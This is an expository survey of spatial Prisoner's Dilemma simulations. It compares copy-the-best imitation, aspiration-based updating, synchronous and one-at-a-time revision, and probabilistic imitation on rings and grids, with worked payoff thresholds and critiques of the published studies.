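| 7/5 to 3/2 | becomes 9 and stops | grows in every direction |
| 3/2 to 8/5 | becomes 9 and stops | grows from its sides, not its corners |
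| 8/5 to 5/3 | keeps growing | grows from its sides, not its corners |
| 5/3 to 2 | keeps growing | stays at 9 |

When 1.5 ≤ T < 8/5, one defector therefore reduces the population's total payoff only slightly. It leads to a square of nine defectors, who each earn at most 5T, less than the 8 they would earn if everyone cooperated. Cooperators near the square also lose, so this is a small tragedy of the commons, but it does not spread.

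Between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can both grow. A defector at the corner of a large square of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns more than 8, so the cooperators around it copy it. A defector on a straight side has only three and earns less than 5, so it copies the cooperators it faces. Each advance creates new corners and straight sides. Clusters of cooperators expand, collide, break up and form again.

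In Nowak's simulations on a 100 × 100 grid, cooperators were the majority for T up to 1.55, with lines or networks of defectors running between them. At T = 1.65 the pattern kept changing, but the share of cooperators stayed close to 0.30. At T = 1.70 a few unchanging clusters of cooperators remained among defectors. The final share of cooperators depended strongly on the starting pattern when T was below 8/5 or above 5/3, but hardly at all when T was between those values.

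Nowak and May's 1992 study included self-interaction, which raises the changing range to between 9/5 and 2, because the corner defector's 5T must exceed 9 and the side defector's 3T must be less than 6. Wu, Fu and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, recount the original findings. For T between 1.75 and 1.8, the pattern was irregular but static, and the share of cooperators depended on the starting arrangement. For T between 1.8 and 2, the pattern changed chaotically, and the share was near 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318, from almost any starting arrangement. With four neighbours and no self-interaction, Nowak puts the changing range at 4/3 to 3/2. Pereira and colleagues mistakenly attribute that range to eight neighbours with self-interaction.

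Without self-interaction, a population with a cooperator share of 0.30 and T just below 5/3 earns between 30% and 50% of what it would earn if everyone cooperated. It would earn nothing if cooperators died out. Total payoff is 8 points for each cooperator plus T − 1 for each mixed pair, and each cooperator is in at most eight mixed pairs, so total payoff as a fraction of its maximum lies between the share of cooperators and T times that share.

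Even this may not last, since every run on a finite grid must eventually freeze or enter a cycle. In the chaotic range with self-interaction, Wu and colleagues found that 20 × 20 grids reached a cycle within hundreds or thousands of rounds, while 30 × 30 grids generally took millions. They also repeated a famous run from the 1992 study, which starts with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators and produces a long series of symmetrical patterns. After about a billion rounds, it settled into a cycle of four patterns in which 16 clusters of six cooperators rotated among defectors. Cooperators then made up 0.98% of the population, and total payoff was below 2% of its maximum. The figure of 0.318 therefore describes a very long intermediate stage. On a large grid, no one would see that stage end, but on a small grid the figure can badly overstate how much cooperation survives.

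Cooperation also drops sharply at the upper end of the changing range. Segovia-Martin ran the game without self-interaction 1,000 times at each value of T, starting with half the players cooperating on a 100 × 100 grid and stopping after 100 rounds. The average share of cooperators was 0.43 at T = 1.60, 0.21 at T = 1.65 and about 0.0002 at T = 1.67. The first figure needs care because 1.60 is itself a threshold, at which corner defectors and inner cooperators tie. The second is lower than Nowak's 0.30, probably because some runs had not recovered from their early losses after 100 rounds. The third is an average of about two cooperators per run, but the smallest cluster that survives at that temptation has nine members, so most runs must have ended with no cooperators.

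Segovia-Martin attributes the drop to the break-up of smaller and less regular clusters, not to rectangular blocks losing their ability to grow. Nowak's analysis makes this hard to accept in full, because a square of nine cooperators stops growing at exactly 5/3. Below that value, a single surviving square can spread cooperation across the grid again. Above it, only the few cooperators that survive the first rounds remain.

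On Segovia-Martin's random networks, cooperation declined at a much lower T than on the grid. The share of cooperators was about 0.92 up to T = 1.10, fell to 0.19 at T = 1.45, and stayed near 0.001 from T = 1.55 to 1.95. Since z, the payoffs and the rule were the same as on the grid, the difference must come from how the links are arranged. Neighbours on a grid tend to share neighbours, which helps cooperators surround one another.

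### Collapse and recovery on a ring

A ring with z = 8 makes it easier to see why cooperation can collapse at first and then recover. Suppose four defectors stand in a row with long rows of cooperators on both sides. Each defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. What happens next depends on T:

- **T = 1.55.** The defectors earn 7.75. Every cooperator who can see them can also see a cooperator who earned 8, so none of them switches. The defectors see no cooperator who earned more than 7, so they don't switch either, and the row stays at four.
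- **T = 1.7.** The defectors earn 8.5, and the four nearest cooperators on each side copy them. The row jumps to twelve. The defectors at its ends now earn only 6.8 and can see a cooperator who earned 7, so they switch back. The row shrinks to ten, eight, six and four, and then jumps to twelve again.
- **T = 1.8.** The row jumps to twelve and stays there, because the defectors at its ends earn 7.2, more than any cooperator they can see.

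At T = 1.7, total payoff is 18 points below its maximum when the row has four defectors and 82 points below when it has twelve. The four defectors who set off the increase had each earned more than the 8 points they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. One round later, nobody in the row earned more than 6.8 points.

A random start contains many short rows of defectors with plenty of cooperating neighbours, so defection spreads quickly from all of them. Once the rows are long, they shrink by one player at each end per round. Pereira and colleagues found this sequence in simulations on their ring, averaged over 1,000 runs per setting. With T = 1.60 and 90% of players cooperating at the start, the share of cooperators dropped abruptly in the first rounds, rose again quickly and then oscillated around a steady average, both with z = 8 and with self-interaction (their z = 9).

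Pereira and colleagues call the state just after the drop a tragedy of the commons. The name fits the payoffs, but in these runs total payoff partly recovered as players at the borders copied successful cooperators, without any agreement or concern for the total. In pictures of whole runs, the clusters of defectors appear as triangles that narrow over time. Some vanish, while others continue as thin bands, often with a saw-toothed edge like the one the row at T = 1.7 would produce.

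In the simulations, cooperators died out, survived as a minority or became the majority. Pereira and colleagues report that cooperation and defection coexist within a range of T, which is 9/5 to 2 when z = 9. Cooperation is favoured below this range and defection above it. The row of four defectors gives the same limits once each cooperator receives its extra point, because the row expands if 5T exceeds 9 and its ends retreat if 4T is below 8.

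With z = 8, they report a range of 8/5 to 5/3. The upper limit is probably wrong. They label it n = 1 and m = 3, but the formula gives 7/4 for those values, and the ends of a long row on this ring also stop retreating at 7/4. The value 5/3 applies to a straight border on the square grid.

These ranges leave out the effect of the starting share, which can be large. In *Exhaustive exploration of Prisoner's Dilemma parameter space in one-dimensional cellular automata*, Pereira, Martinez and Espíndola (2007) raised T in steps of 0.01 and the starting share in steps of 0.1, and recorded the lowest starting share at which cooperators ended up as the majority.

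| Temptation T | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 8, no self-interaction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| z = 9, with self-interaction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

An entry of 1.0 means that cooperators became the majority only if everyone cooperated from the start. The required starting share of cooperators rises with T largely because cooperators need longer rows to survive. With z = 8 and T = 1.4, a row of seven cooperators between two long rows of defectors survives because the middle cooperator earns 6 and the defectors at the border earn 5.6. At T = 1.8, the row needs nine cooperators. If 30% of players cooperate at the start, the chance that nine given players in a row all cooperate is about one in 50,000.

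A starting share of 0.9 is not enough at T = 1.8 because a lone defector converts four cooperators on each side, and the resulting row of nine never shrinks. A player is safe in the first round only if it and nearly all its eight neighbours started as cooperators, and the chance that all nine did is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A small minority of scattered defectors can therefore take over most of the ring, although the same number in one long row would gain nothing.

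Pereira and colleagues found that, at intermediate values of T and of the starting share, small changes in the starting arrangement could change the result from a majority of cooperators to a majority of defectors. This region narrowed as z increased, and self-interaction made less difference. The results for z = 19 and z = 20 were similar.

### When cooperating with a defector costs something

Setting P = S = 0 favours cooperators, because defectors earn nothing from each other and a player who meets a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) instead varied T and P on a grid with z = 4, keeping R = 3 and S = 0.

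With T = 3.5 and P = 0.5, cooperators became the majority from starting shares of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and even from a single square of nine cooperators. Raising T to 3.9 produced clusters that kept growing and splitting, with cooperators in the minority on average. With T = 4.5 and P = 1, a square of nine cooperators grew to thirteen and stopped.

Clusters stop protecting cooperators on this grid as P rises further. If T + P exceeds 2R, defectors take over from a random start, as they did in Lindgren and Nordahl's simulations. A perfectly straight border would still hold, but defectors get through any irregularity. If T + 3P exceeds 4R, a defector needs only one cooperating neighbour to earn more than every cooperator, and even a straight border fails. The textbook Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs lie exactly on the first limit, so a slight rise in T or P would let defectors take over this grid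 from a random start.

Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, reaches a similar conclusion by varying S instead, with R = 1 and P = 0. On the same kind of grid, each member of a square of four cooperators earns 2 + 2S, while a defector beside it earns T. The square can grow only if

T < 2 + 2S.

When S = 0, this holds for every T below 2, but when S = −0.3, T has to be below 1.4. In Hauert's simulations, which started with either 20% or 80% cooperators on a 51 × 51 grid, this line roughly marked the limit of the region where fixed neighbours helped cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a region Hauert calls small but important. Beyond the line, clusters with purely diagonal borders could still survive when T was below 2, but they were likely to form only in runs that started with 80% cooperators. Cooperators can therefore survive under the copy-the-best rule, but Nowak and May's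 payoffs make this result look more general than it is.

### A map of where copying is chaotic

In *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, published in July 2026, Ozgur Aydogmus maps how sensitive the game is to small changes for different combinations of T and S, on a grid with z = 4, R = 1 and P = 0. Aydogmus takes a random pattern, makes a copy with a few players' actions reversed, runs both under the copy-the-best rule and counts the places where they differ.

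The map divides into four regions, depending on whether a very small difference grows in the first round and whether any difference remains in the long run. Where small differences shrink and disappear, the game is orderly. Where they grow but eventually disappear, the chaos is temporary, and where they grow and remain, it is sustained. In the fourth region, very small differences shrink, but larger ones can keep the chaos going indefinitely. Aydogmus checked this last result on grids of up to 200 × 200 players and in runs of up to 100,000 rounds.

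Payoff-balance lines explain most of the boundaries. Each line joins the combinations of T and S at which a given cooperator and defector on opposite sides of a border earn the same. The lines extend the threshold temptations to values of S other than 0. For example, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4 and a defector with three earns 3T, so they balance at T = 4/3 whatever the value of S. A cooperator with three earns 3 + S and a defector with two earns 2T, so they balance when T = (3 + S)/2. At S = 0 the two lines give 4/3 and 3/2, the limits of the changing range that Nowak reports for four neighbours.

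In the Prisoner's Dilemma, sustained chaos occurs between these lines, in a small triangle where S is between −1/3 and 0. Schweitzer and colleagues had earlier used the same two comparisons to locate their unstable clusters.

Aydogmus ran the map with starting shares of cooperators of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, because the share determines which local patterns are common at first. When few players cooperate, the early changes depend on whether cooperators in pairs and other small groups can spread, and when most do, they depend on whether a lone defector can convert its neighbours. The boundary of early growth therefore moves considerably with the starting share. The boundary of sustained chaos follows the same lines at all three shares, because clusters form and break up during the run and produce similar local patterns. Even when only 20% cooperate at the start, thick clusters of cooperators, which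 are almost absent at first, appear later and then become vulnerable to defectors.

None of this measures how well the population does. If two copies of a run both freeze, they show no differences whether nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects. At S = 0, for instance, the map shows no sustained chaos at T = 1.2 or T = 1.8, but cooperators on this grid typically end up as the majority at T = 1.2 and the minority at T = 1.8. Calculating total payoff would require the numbers of cooperators and mixed pairs, which the map doesn't record.

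## Judging one's own payoff instead of copying

A player who copies the highest earner cannot stop defecting if all its neighbours defect. Under the aspiration rule, each player compares its own payoff with a fixed level, keeps its action if it earned more, and otherwise switches to the other action. It can therefore take up an action that none of its neighbours is using.

Pereira and Martinez trace the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who proposed in 1911 that satisfaction strengthens a behaviour and discomfort weakens it. Their 2009 study applied this rule to a ring of players. They concluded that a population earns more when its members attend only to their own payoffs, whereas greed for the highest payoff "can cause the ruin of all".

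### The rule on a ring

Pereira and Martinez simulated 1,000 players who all update at once. The payoffs were T, R = 1, P = −R and S = −T, so each cooperating neighbour adds to a player's payoff and each defecting neighbour subtracts from it. The aspiration level was 0, and a player who earns exactly 0 switches. They varied T from 1 to 2 and averaged the results over 1,000 random starts for each setting.

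Two short calculations show who is satisfied:

- A cooperator with c cooperating neighbours earns cR − (z − c)T, which is positive if c > zT/(R + T).
- A defector with d defecting neighbours earns (z − d)T − dR, which is positive if d < zT/(R + T).

The limit is the same for cooperators and defectors. With z = 8 and T = 1.5 it is 4.8, so a cooperator needs at least five cooperating neighbours, while a defector can tolerate up to four defecting ones. Only the number of these neighbours matters, not their positions.

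Long borders between cooperators and defectors are unstable under this rule. A cooperator at such a border has z/2 neighbours of each kind and earns (z/2)(R − T), which is negative when T exceeds R, so it switches. The cooperators beside a row of defectors stay satisfied only if the row is short (three players or fewer when z = 8 and T = 1.5).

The simulations ended in one of two phases. In the cooperative phase, most players cooperate. In what Pereira and Martinez call the quasi-regular phase, the share of cooperators stays close to one half, although many players switch in every round. They explain that one cluster switches to cooperation just as a neighbouring cluster switches to defection. They found no defective phase, because players in a large cluster of defectors earn negative payoffs and switch.

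They also found that starting with 10% cooperators leads to the same result as starting with 90%. This follows from the rule, because a pattern and its exact reverse produce the same next round unless someone earns exactly zero. For example, a satisfied cooperator keeps cooperating. If it and all its neighbours had done the opposite, it would have been a dissatisfied defector and switched to cooperation. Under copying, cooperators often lost when their starting share was low.

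### What the shares of cooperators say about payoffs

Pereira and Martinez state that the mean payoff is higher under the aspiration rule than under copying, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They simulated the two rules with different games. The copying simulations used Nowak and May's payoffs, in which R is 1 and P and S are both 0. In the aspiration game, P exceeds S by T − R, so no change of units can turn one set of payoffs into the other. Pereira and Martinez also plotted shares of cooperators, not payoffs.

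For the aspiration game, the missing payoffs are easy to work out. T + S and R + P are both zero, so the number of mixed pairs has no effect on the total. If ρ is the share of cooperators, the mean payoff per player is exactly

zR(2ρ − 1).

The average payoff is zR if everyone cooperates, −zR if everyone defects, and near zero in the quasi-regular phase. The average player in that phase therefore earns about the level it is trying to exceed. Pereira and Martinez describe the phase as the worst outcome under the aspiration rule but much better than defection, which is consistent with the formula.

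Comparing raw payoffs between the two studies would be misleading. With Nowak and May's payoff table, a population's mean payoff is above zero if any neighbouring cooperators survive, so it would appear to do better than the quasi-regular phase even if nearly all its members defected.

### Both rules in the same game

A fair comparison uses the same payoffs for each rule. Here they are T = 1.5, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −1.5, which satisfy both conditions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each run starts with one defector in a large ring of cooperators, and the table gives the number of defectors in each round.

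| Round | Aspiration, z = 4 | Copying, z = 4 | Aspiration, z = 2 | Copying, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

With z = 4, the defector earns 6 and each of its four neighbours earns 1.5. Everyone earns more than zero, so nobody switches under the aspiration rule. Under copying, the four neighbours see that the defector earned 6 and defect too, making a row of five defectors. The two at the ends then earn 1 and can see a cooperator who earned 1.5, so they switch back, leaving three. The next two do the same, leaving one, and the cycle repeats. Each defector lowers the total payoff by 2zR, which is 8 points here, so the loss averages 24 points under copying and stays at 8 under the aspiration rule.

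With z = 2 the ranking reverses. Under copying, defection stops spreading at three players because T + P is below 2R. Under the aspiration rule, a cooperator with one defecting neighbour earns −0.5 and switches, while a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 0.5 and stays. So a player cooperates in the next round only if it and both its neighbours all made the same choice in the current one. Switching spreads outwards by one player on each side per round, leaving a changing pattern of cooperators and defectors behind it. From the third round until the two fronts meet on the far side of the ring, at least four players defect, so total payoff is lower than under copying.

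This small case also contradicts part of the argument that the aspiration rule prevents a tragedy of the commons. Pereira and Martinez reason that no player's negative payoff persists for more than one round. The original defector on the z = 2 ring earns 3 and then −2, −3 and −2 in the next three rounds. It switches each time, but its neighbours change their behaviour too, so its payoff stays negative.

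A random start supports their conclusion much better. Suppose half the players on a long ring with z = 2 cooperate at first. Under copying, only cooperators in long enough rows survive. Their final share is 9/64, or about 14%, and the mean payoff is −1.44. Under the aspiration rule, the share stays near one half and the mean payoff is near zero. Copying limits the damage from a single defector well, but on this ring it can't rebuild cooperation when half the players start by defecting.

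### When everyone is satisfied and worse off

The aspiration rule can also produce a tragedy of the commons in the full sense, with everyone earning less than under universal cooperation. Take the ring with z = 8 and T = 1.5, and repeat this pattern of nine players all the way round:

D D D C C C C C C

Every cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Every defector has six cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones, so it earns 9 − 2 = 7. All earn more than the aspiration level, so nobody ever switches, yet each would earn 8 if everyone cooperated. The same pattern is stable for any T above 1 and below 5/3. It also fits on a ring of 1,000 if one row of cooperators has a seventh member.

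Copying the most successful neighbour would do far worse from the same start. Every cooperator can see a defector who earned 7, so all of them would defect at once and the population would earn −8 per player forever. The aspiration rule leaves a mean payoff of about 2.7, so in this example it prevents the worst outcome but doesn't prevent the tragedy.

A random start may not lead to this particular pattern, but populations do settle into states that satisfy everyone. Fort and Viola's 2005 paper *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata* applied the aspiration rule to square grids with the same form of payoffs. Small grids, such as six by six, often stopped changing with every player earning more than zero. Fort and Viola call these states Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could earn more without someone else earning less. A state can satisfy everyone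 without being Pareto optimal, as the pattern of nine shows.

Zero is a low standard. Under this rule, a cooperator earning 0.5 has no reason to change, and neither does the defector exploiting it. Pereira and Martinez acknowledge that defectors can exploit players who follow the aspiration rule, because each player attends only to its own payoff. They still recommend that players who cannot coordinate seek a positive payoff, even if it isn't the highest possible, and say this could maximise the population's payoff. But in the pattern of nine, everyone has a positive payoff and the total is a third of its maximum.

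### Why everyone has to switch together

The aspiration rule escapes universal defection. When everyone defects, each player earns −zR, so all of them switch to cooperation. In the next round each earns zR and has no reason to switch again.

This works only because they all switch at once. If players revise one at a time, the first to switch becomes a lone cooperator and earns −zT, even less than before. Other players may switch too, but the population can never reach full cooperation, because the last defector would have only cooperating neighbours. It would earn zT, well above zero, and keep defecting.

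A fully connected population shows how much depends on this. With T = 1.5, cooperators are satisfied if more than about 60% of the others cooperate, and defectors if more than about 40% do. When all players update at once:

- above 60%, nobody switches;
- between 40% and 60%, the cooperators switch, which leaves everyone defecting, and then everyone switches to cooperation;
- below 40%, everyone switches, which takes the share above 60%.

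At least about 60% of players end up cooperating, whatever their initial choices, whereas a single defector ends cooperation in one revision when players copy their most successful neighbour. But if players revise one at a time, a population that starts below 60% cooperation ends up hovering around 40%. Above that share, only cooperators want to switch, and below it, more defectors than cooperators want to switch. The mean payoff at around 40% cooperation is below the aspiration level.

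Fort and Viola's simulations show a similar drop on a grid. They used 100 × 100 players, averaged results over 100 random starts, and let a player who earned exactly zero switch with probability one half. With z = 4, about 49% of players cooperated when all updated at once and T was below 3, but only about 34% did when they updated in sequence. By the formula for mean payoff, the average payoff fell from almost zero to a loss of about a third of what full cooperation would have earned.

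Even when everyone updated at once, the large grids did worse than one might expect from the ring's cooperative phase. The last column uses the same formula, where 100% is the payoff under full cooperation.

| Neighbours | Temptation T | Share of cooperators | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.485 | −3% |
| 4 | above 3 | 0.280 | −44% |
| 8 | 1 to 5/3 | 0.563 | 13% |
| 8 | 5/3 to 3 | 0.436 | −13% |
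| 8 | 3 to 7 | 0.366 | −27% |
| 8 | above 7 | 0.320 | −36% |

Players earned more than zero on average in only one of the six ranges. Pereira and Martinez studied T only up to 2, but with eight neighbours even T = 1.8 produces a majority of defectors on the grid, which would count as a defective phase by their definition. A ring and a grid with the same z have the same thresholds, because satisfaction depends only on the number of cooperating neighbours, but their final shares of cooperators may differ.

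Copying may well do better than the aspiration rule on the grid with z = 4. In a square of four cooperators among defectors, each cooperator earns 2 − 2T, while the defectors beside them earn T − 3, so under copying the square grows if T is below 5/3. At T = 1.5, even this small group could therefore spread, whereas the aspiration rule keeps the share of cooperators just under one half in the same game. Fort and Viola did not simulate copying, so how far cooperators would spread from a random start remains open.

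### How many neighbours each player has

A second 2009 paper, by Pereira and Martinez in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares the two rules at T = 1 on rings with z from 2 to 30. It uses a different payoff table for each rule, so only the shares of cooperators are comparable, not the payoffs. At T = 1 both tables have T = R and P = S, so a player's action has no effect on its own payoff. Durán and Mulet had treated this case as trivial because, they argued, nobody would ever switch.

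Players switched anyway, because their payoffs still depended on their neighbours. Without self-interaction, copying usually led nearly all players to cooperate if more than half did so at first. If fewer than about 40% did, the share of cooperators tended to fall, and the results varied greatly from run to run. With self-interaction, a starting share of 10% was enough for cooperation to become established. So copying can spread defection even when defecting earns no more than cooperating.

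Under the aspiration rule, most players cooperated for every z except 2 and 4 without self-interaction, where the share of cooperators stayed near one half. In the other cases, more neighbours meant fewer cooperators. Under copying, more neighbours meant more cooperators, which Pereira and Martinez suggest is because a cooperator is then more likely to have another cooperator to play with. Copying failed to establish cooperation at z = 2, but this result probably depends on the tie rule, because a cooperator next to a lone defector may see that defector and another cooperator both earning 2.

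More neighbours do not always reduce cooperation under the aspiration rule either. On Fort and Viola's grid at low T, the share of cooperators rose from 0.49 with four neighbours to 0.56 with eight and about 0.8 with twelve, although the last figure held only for T below 7/5. For a different rule that combines aspiration with imitation, *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well mixed populations* (2021) finds that cooperation falls as the number of neighbours rises and is lowest in a well-mixed population.

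### Copying only neighbours who earn enough

Players can also judge a neighbour's score before copying it. In *Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata revisited* (2005), Alonso, Fernández and Fort proposed that a player always copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour reached a minimum score. If the neighbour fell short, the player does the opposite with a small probability, which they set at 0.1. The minimum represents the food, energy or money someone needs to get by.

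They tested this on a grid with R = 1, P = 0.5 and S = 0, where ordinary copying ended in universal defection. A defector surrounded by eight defectors earns 4. Once the minimum exceeded 4, such defectors no longer counted as worth copying, some of their neighbours tried cooperation, and cooperators survived at every T between 1 and 2. Cooperation peaked when T was close to 1 and the minimum was between about 6 and 8. In that range, a defector needs at least four cooperating neighbours to reach the minimum, but cooperators in the middle of a cluster reach it easily.

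Raising the minimum payoff above 8 undermined cooperation, because even a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours fell short. When nobody could reach the minimum, about 10% of players cooperated, which is the probability that a player does the opposite of a successful defector.

Alonso and colleagues then had each player check whether its own score reached a minimum. A player that reached the minimum usually kept its action, even if a neighbour had earned more. A player that fell short usually copied its best neighbour if that neighbour had reached the minimum, and usually did the opposite if the neighbour had not. With T = 1.06 and a minimum of 6.9, about 91% of players cooperated.

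More strangely, about 75% of players cooperated at T = 1.5 with a minimum payoff of 11.9. Because T + S equals R + P in this game, the share of cooperators again determines the mean payoff, which was 7 out of a maximum mean of 8. Yet only defectors with eight cooperating neighbours could reach 11.9, as they earned 12. Nearly everyone fell short of the minimum, even though the population as a whole did well. The most successful neighbour was usually a defector, so players who did the opposite of that neighbour cooperated.

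### Comparing aspiration with imitation more generally

These results come from particular rings and grids, but some later work proves more general limits. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies well-mixed populations in which players revise one at a time and sometimes change action at random. It proves that if every defector always earns more than every cooperator, a broad class of imitation rules can't keep the average share of cooperators above one half. This is because the two actions would be equally common if all payoffs were equal, and giving defectors higher payoffs can only make imitators defect more often.

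The ceiling doesn't apply to copying on a grid, where a cooperator inside a cluster can earn more than a nearby defector. In a well-mixed population, a rule based on one's own payoff can in principle exceed the ceiling. Foster and colleagues tested this in a public goods game, in which N players can each contribute to a pot that is multiplied by r and shared equally. A player gets back r/N of their own contribution, so contributing lowers their payoff if r is below N and raises it if r is above N.

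Under the aspiration rule, the share of cooperators exceeded one half in 90% of the parameter combinations with r above N, where contributing was already in each player's own interest, and in none of those with r below N. Below N, the rule still avoided the very low levels of cooperation that the imitation rules could produce, because players who all defected would miss their target and start switching.

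Networks don't remove this limit when payoffs have only a weak influence on decisions. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations*, derived the condition for cooperation to become the more common action under aspiration rules. It is

R + S > T + P,

whatever the network. No Prisoner's Dilemma can satisfy it, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Cooperation can still prevail if players expect more when they defect than when they cooperate, since defectors are then harder to satisfy. The pattern of nine suggests why this would help: its defectors were content with 7, and a standard of 7.5 for defectors alone would have made them switch.

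Other models let each player weigh its own standard against what its neighbours earn. *Evolution of cooperation in prisoner's dilemma game* (2022) varies this weight in a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma and finds an optimal mixture. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) lets players on a network differ in how they compare themselves with others, and searches for the combinations that most favour cooperation. In this paper, comparison can either support or undermine cooperation, which is a weaker claim than the one Pereira and Martinez made about greed.

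Wang, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas*, report that adding aspiration to imitation greatly increased cooperation. Players on a 200 × 200 grid with z = 4 considered both a neighbour's latest payoff and a score for its past performance. At T = 1.1, cooperators quickly died out under ordinary imitation but survived when players also considered the score. Raising the aspiration level reduced cooperation, probably because cooperators had more difficulty meeting the higher level.

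In Wang and colleagues' equations, a cooperator's score rises when it meets the aspiration level and falls when it misses, but a defector's score does the opposite. This doesn't match their description of the score as rising after a success and falling after a failure. The equations give successful cooperators a bonus that successful defectors don't get, so the simulations can't separate the effect of aspiration from that of the bonus.

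In all these models, the players' rule is fixed in advance. Fort and Sicardi, in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 × 2 Spatial Games*, instead let players on a grid copy the whole rule of their most successful neighbour. They started with all 16 rules that base a player's next action on its own last action and what most of its neighbours did. One of these is a version of win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and defects after exploiting cooperators or being exploited by defectors.

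Across the games tested, the most robust winner was a more forgiving rule, which also returns to cooperation after exploiting cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours, many rules coexisted as long as players made no mistakes. When mistakes became more common, only two rules survived, neither of which was win-stay, lose-shift.

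## Timing, chance and other ways of revising an action

In most of the copying simulations described so far, all players revise their actions at the same moment and always copy the most successful neighbour they can see. Players can copy success without doing either. People and animals rarely act simultaneously, and they can copy a more successful neighbour only occasionally. If these details determine whether cooperation survives, its survival or collapse can't be attributed to copying success in itself.

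### Players who revise one at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that natural societies seldom have a clock that makes everyone act together. They repeated the run from Nowak and May's 1992 study in which one defector starts in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators, with z = 8 and self-interaction. When all players updated at once, the usual symmetrical patterns appeared. Huberman and Glance then made the time steps so short that at most one player revised per step. Players still copied the highest earner around them and revised as often, on average, as before. Within about a hundred rounds, everyone was defecting and total payoff had fallen to zero.

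The payoffs at a straight border suggest why timing matters so much. The patterns in that run require T to be between 1.8 and 2, so this example uses T = 1.9. A cooperator at the border earns 6, including its extra point, and the defector facing it earns 5.7. If all the border defectors revise together, the whole row switches to cooperation and the border moves forward. If only one revises, it sticks out from the border and gives the defectors on either side an extra cooperating neighbour. Those defectors now earn 7.6, more than the 7 earned by the best-paid cooperator they can see, so they keep defecting. The player who switched sees the same payoffs and switches back at its next revision.

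Defectors, by contrast, can spread whether players revise together or one at a time. At T = 1.9, a defector at the corner of a large block of defectors earns 5T = 9.5, more than any cooperator, so the cooperators around it switch to defecting. A player that switches to cooperation alone goes back to defecting only if 4T exceeds 7, and corner defectors spread only if 5T exceeds 9. Both conditions hold only when T is above 9/5, so one-at-a-time updating should do much less harm below that value.

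Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied to Huberman and Glance in 1994. Grilo and Correia point out in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2007) that Huberman and Glance had tested only one combination of payoffs. The reply varied the payoffs, the timing and how strictly players copied their most successful neighbour, and cooperation survived one-at-a-time updating under many of these conditions. According to Saif and Gade, in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating lead to different outcomes when the temptation T lies between 1.8 and 2. So Huberman and Glance were right about the range that gave the 1992 study its chaotic patterns, but their result doesn't carry over to lower temptations, where cooperators survive with either timing.

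The reply also defended simultaneous updating as realistic for many organisms, which interact in one phase and reproduce in another. Grilo and Correia find it artificial to update either everyone at once or one individual at a time, because interactions take time and several usually overlap, but they don't necessarily all end together.

### Players who are partly in step

Saif and Gade tested the cases in between. They set the temptation to defect, T, at 1.83 and let each player revise with probability p in each round. When p was below about 0.9, everyone ended up defecting, just as with one-at-a-time updating. Above that value, cooperators persisted. Their share jumped at this threshold instead of rising gradually, and just below it a mixed population could last for more than a million rounds before everyone defected. The results were the same whether the population started with 50% cooperators,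 90%, or anything in between.

Grilo and Correia tested temptations from 1.02 to 1.7 on an 80 × 80 grid without self-interaction. In their model, a player copies one of its neighbours or itself, with a probability proportional to payoff raised to a power m. A very large m gives the copy-the-best rule, while a small m means that players sometimes copy less successful neighbours. When players always copied the best, cooperation tended to fall as fewer of them revised together. A small change in timing had a large effect at three temptations, including 1.61, which lies in the range where patterns on this grid never settle.

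When m was small, the effect of timing reversed, and cooperation rose as fewer players revised at the same time. Revising out of step therefore harms cooperation mainly among players who copy the best, and chiefly at high temptations. However, Grilo and Correia let each run settle for only 200 rounds, which may be too few for the looser rules.

Huberman and Glance themselves found that cooperation could survive one-at-a-time updating when players relied on out-of-date payoffs, and that longer delays led to more cooperation. This is probably because players who act at different moments on old information still respond to much the same past pattern.

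### Probabilistic imitation and best response

Probabilistic imitation is the milder form of copying that Cooper and colleagues studied on a ring. A player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with probability

(neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / (largest possible difference).

In a Prisoner's Dilemma the largest difference is z(T − S).

Such copying is slow. With z = 8, T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.7, a cooperator at a straight border earns 5 + 3S = 2.9 and a defector there earns 3T = 3.3. The cooperator compares itself with a defector with probability 3/8 and then copies it with probability 0.4/14.4, so it has about a 1% chance of switching each round. Under the copy-the-best rule it never switches, because the cooperators behind it earn more than the defectors.

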